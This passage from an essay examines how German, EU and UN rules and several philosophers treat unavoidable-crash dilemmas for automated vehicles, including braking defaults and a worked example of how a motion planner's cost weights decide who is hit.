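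The commission did not endorse the vaccine argument's conclusion. It held that a car must not sacrifice one person to save several others, and that nobody has a duty of solidarity to die for other people. It added that the answer may be different when several lives are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many innocent people to save. Choosing the action that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable in that case, but the members couldn't agree and asked for further research.

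In Danaher's street scenario, the commission's principles conflict. The car must not sacrifice uninvolved people to save its passenger, because the passenger helps to create the risks of traffic. It is unclear whether pedestrians who have stumbled into the road count as uninvolved. But the commission also refuses to oblige a car's user to die for others. Its own example is a hillside road where the car can either hit children playing ahead or go over the cliff. A human driver could choose to give up their own life, but in a highly automated car the choice comes from outside, even if the programmer gets the ethics right. This fairly describes what passengers lose, but it doesn't identify an alternative for a driverless car, because a passenger without a steering wheel can't make the choice either.

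### What German and European law requires

The federal government turned part of this into law. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill for the Autonomous Driving Act, requires every driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that:

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of what is at stake when some harm is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority;
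- does not weight people by personal characteristics when a danger to human life is unavoidable.

These provisions have been in force since July 2021. They include the commission's rule 7 and its ban on weighing people by personal features, but not its ban on offsetting victims against one another or its protection for uninvolved people. They don't require cars to save the greater number. The German government explained that a law can't regulate individual dilemmas because any list of them would have gaps, so general limits on programming were more suitable.

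A decree from Germany's transport ministry, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (2022), took effect on 1 July 2022. It adds that when a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not protect those people less than its occupants. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", after the remark by Mercedes-Benz's Christoph von Hugo.

| Crash rule | Commission (2017) | Act and decree |
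|---|---|---|
| **Passenger-first** | Forbidden if it sacrifices uninvolved people | Forbidden |
| **Compulsory self-sacrifice** | Rejected | Not mentioned |
| **Counting lives** | Members disagreed | Not mentioned |
| **Weighting by life-years** | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **Lottery** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| **More risk for whoever is at fault** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Something the Act doesn't mention can still be unlawful under Germany's constitution. Most German legal scholars read the constitution's dignity clause as a strict ban on offsetting one life against another. A manufacturer that counts lives would be following the Act's instruction to reduce harm but might still lose in the Constitutional Court.

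The ban on personal characteristics also creates a problem for any rule that, like Leben's, uses age and size to estimate survival chances. The bill's explanatory notes give age, gender and physical constitution as examples of characteristics a car may not use to weight people. If a car spares an old man because he is frailer than the young woman beside him, it has arguably weighted them by such characteristics, even though its software only calculated each person's chance of survival.

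The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain the same tension. They forbid weighting people by personal characteristics or ranking those outside the car below those inside, but they also require the car's strategy for avoiding or softening collisions to account for road users' vulnerability. These requirements are compatible if vulnerability means being on foot or on a bicycle, but they conflict if it includes a personal characteristic such as age. Like the German Act, the rules don't mention a choice between a larger and a smaller group.

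In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černý et al., 2020), an expert group advising the European Commission declined to offer a specific solution to dilemmas. The group, which included Danaher, doubted that a car could easily switch from ordinary risk reduction to a special mode for dilemmas, and wanted the public involved in deciding.

### Is this a question for ethicists?

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that most of this literature answers the wrong kind of question. They define a moral question as what *I* should do, given that other people's interests matter for their own sake, and a political question as what *we* should do, given our ends and the means available. In their view, a human driver in an emergency faces a moral question, but a car doesn't, because it isn't a moral agent. A legislator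 who regulates cars faces a political question.

They add that ethicists couldn't settle the matter anyway. Even if some philosophers found the correct moral theory and told parliament, others would give it incompatible advice, and deciding what to do when experts disagree is a political problem.

Himmelreich had made the related argument that moral philosophy is about individual conduct, while political philosophy is about how people who disagree can live under common arrangements. Heather Roff had argued that cars constantly trade off values such as privacy, safety and fairness, and that society has to set their relative importance. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues agree with both arguments but think both writers still treat the matter as ethics. They also reject Himmelreich's idea of settling it by social choice. In their view, legislators should serve the general ends of the community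 and treat people's opinions about crashes as facts to consider, not as instructions.

The argument is persuasive about who should decide. It also gives a good reason not to let owners choose their own settings, since a legislature that sees cars as one transport system has no need to offer each buyer a choice of moral settings. But even with undisputed authority, legislators still need reasons to vote one way or the other, and the available reasons are mostly the ones philosophers have been arguing about.

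As an example of a political answer, Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues suggest that a parliament might require cars to put pedestrians first in most circumstances, because they are the weaker party. They say this favours no part of society, since anyone can walk one day and go by car the next. But the rule does favour Anna over Ben. Saying that Ben should accept it anyway is a claim about fairness, and calling that claim political doesn't make it easier to defend.

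Judging politics by how well it serves a community's own ends is also risky, because a community might want its cars to protect people of high status. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues could condemn this morally, but they hold that a legislator's job is to find the best means to the community's ends, not to conduct a moral debate. Human rights law exists partly to stop legislators from serving ends like this one.

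They suggest that existing legal principles are more useful than ethics, and discuss an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin. A fallen branch blocks a car's path, and the car could pass it by crossing a double yellow line into an empty lane. A car that strictly obeyed the law would stop and might cause a crash behind it. They reply that the legal doctrine of necessity already covers this case, because it permits breaking a law to avoid a greater evil. The doctrine works well for the branch, but when lives are at stake, lawyers first have to say what counts as a greater evil. The Californian version they cite requires that the act create no greater danger than the one it avoids, which seems to mean comparing totals. The German commission considers it unlawful for a driver to kill one person to save several, so the two legal traditions differ on a point that also divides philosophers.

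### The case for explicit rules

Paulo and Kirchmair think legislators should settle the question openly. In a sentence Hölzer quotes, they write that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill." If the law doesn't specify whether cars should protect the larger group, manufacturers will decide, and they have little reason to publish their decision or even admit they made one.

European human rights law gives this argument some support. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take reasonable steps to protect life, including through traffic law. If a state bans cars from counting lives, the larger group will die in some crashes, but if it requires them to count, it shares responsibility for the deaths of the smaller group. More people die under a lottery than under a rule of always saving the larger group, and setting no rule lets companies decide.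 Since people die under every option, a government can't justify setting no rule by claiming that this avoids responsibility.

Paulo and Kirchmair use a method called collective reflective equilibrium to work out what the rules should be. A policy has more support the better it matches both public preferences and serious moral theories. They use human rights to break ties. On age, for example, Kantians would forbid any distinction, utilitarians would favour the young, and survey results conflict. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore turn to the right to equality, which rules out considering age.

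The tie-breaker works for age because human rights law has definite rules on discrimination. It works less well for numbers. Everyone on Danaher's street has the same right to life, which doesn't determine whether one person's right should give way to those of four others. Hölzer similarly objects that human rights may rule out some options without determining which of the rest to choose.

Paulo and Kirchmair set a limit on saving the greater number. In their microcar case, an empty self-driving car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a tiny car with one passenger into its path. They think this would be wrong, even though they would allow a car to swerve away from a larger group. They concede that no explanation of the difference has convinced many philosophers. Hölzer replies that regulators shouldn't base rules on an intuition nobody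 can explain, and notes that Thomson herself eventually stopped believing that a bystander may turn the trolley.

### Hölzer's reply

Hölzer proposes instead that cars brake by default in crashes. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and speaks for himself. His reasons overlap with Davnall's case for straight-line braking, but he relies more on the limits of software. Current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and leaving the road adds risks they can't estimate well, such as a rollover.

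He finds support in UN Regulation 157, on lane-keeping systems that drive by themselves but can ask a human to take over. It allows a car to swerve only if this:

1. is at least as safe for its occupants and other road users as braking;
2. doesn't cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path;
3. doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

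These conditions would decide most of the cases that philosophers discuss. A car at 100 km/h with an empty lane beside it may swerve. In the truck case it may not, because swerving would hit the elderly pedestrian. Danaher's street is less clear because the wall isn't a road user, so the answer depends on how one reads the safety condition. The two possible readings match the philosophical dispute between protecting each person and adding people up. If the swerve has to be at least as safe for the passenger *and* for the pedestrians, the car must brake. If only their combined safety matters, it may hit the wall.

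Hölzer argues that the German Act also favours braking, because a swerve can be justified as reducing harm only if the car can predict the result well enough. This is true while the car's estimates are poor, but if they improve, the Act's instruction to reduce harm might favour a swerve that the UN conditions forbid, as in the truck case with five passengers. Hölzer seems to accept this, since he recommends braking until cars can manage the uncertainty.

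His argument about fault is weaker. He expects most dilemmas to result from somebody breaking traffic rules, and finds it questionable to weigh law-abiding people against those who caused the danger. Braking in lane is consistent with this view when the person at fault is in front of the car, but in the truck case the truck driver is at fault and five blameless passengers die.

The commission offers a better precedent for a default. It knew that putting people before property can go wrong, for instance if the damaged property is a tanker full of oil or a city's power supply. It adopted the rule anyway because it works in most cases and engineers can implement it. Braking by default also meets both conditions, and anyone who adopts it for those reasons should be equally open about the exceptions.

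### Can a planner decline to choose?

Some people want cars to make no trade-offs between lives. Whether this is possible depends on what they mean, because a motion planner always has to rank one path above the others.

Suppose a team refuses to compare victims. Its planner adds 1,000,000 points to any path that hits people, however many there are and whoever they are. It also adds a few points for harsh driving, as planners normally do. The car can't avoid a collision and has two paths:

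| | Hitting people | Harshness | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brake, hit one person** | 1,000,000 | 8 | 1,000,008 |
| **Swerve, hit three people** | 1,000,000 | 6 | 1,000,006 |

The car swerves into three people rather than hitting one because the swerve gives a slightly smoother ride. Nobody on the team compared one life with three, but their penalty for harshness determined who was hit. If they instead set the collision penalty at 1,000,000 points per person, the planner chooses the path that hits fewer people. If they ignore comfort once a collision is unavoidable, the two paths tie, and they need another rule to choose between them.

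The team can decline to choose victims by writing a rule that doesn't refer to them, such as one that tells the car to brake in its lane. The software then doesn't need to compare people, and nobody has to decide how much one life is worth relative to another. But the team can't avoid influencing who gets hurt, and it can predict much of the pattern before it sells the first car. A network trained end to end has no list of penalties to inspect, but its training still determines which path the car takes.

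Outsiders would find it hard to discover how a car had ranked its options. The German bill requires the keeper of a driverless car to store thirteen kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration and weather, when there is an accident, a near miss or an unplanned swerve. The list doesn't include rejected paths or their scores, so investigators could establish that a car swerved but not how it had ranked the alternatives.
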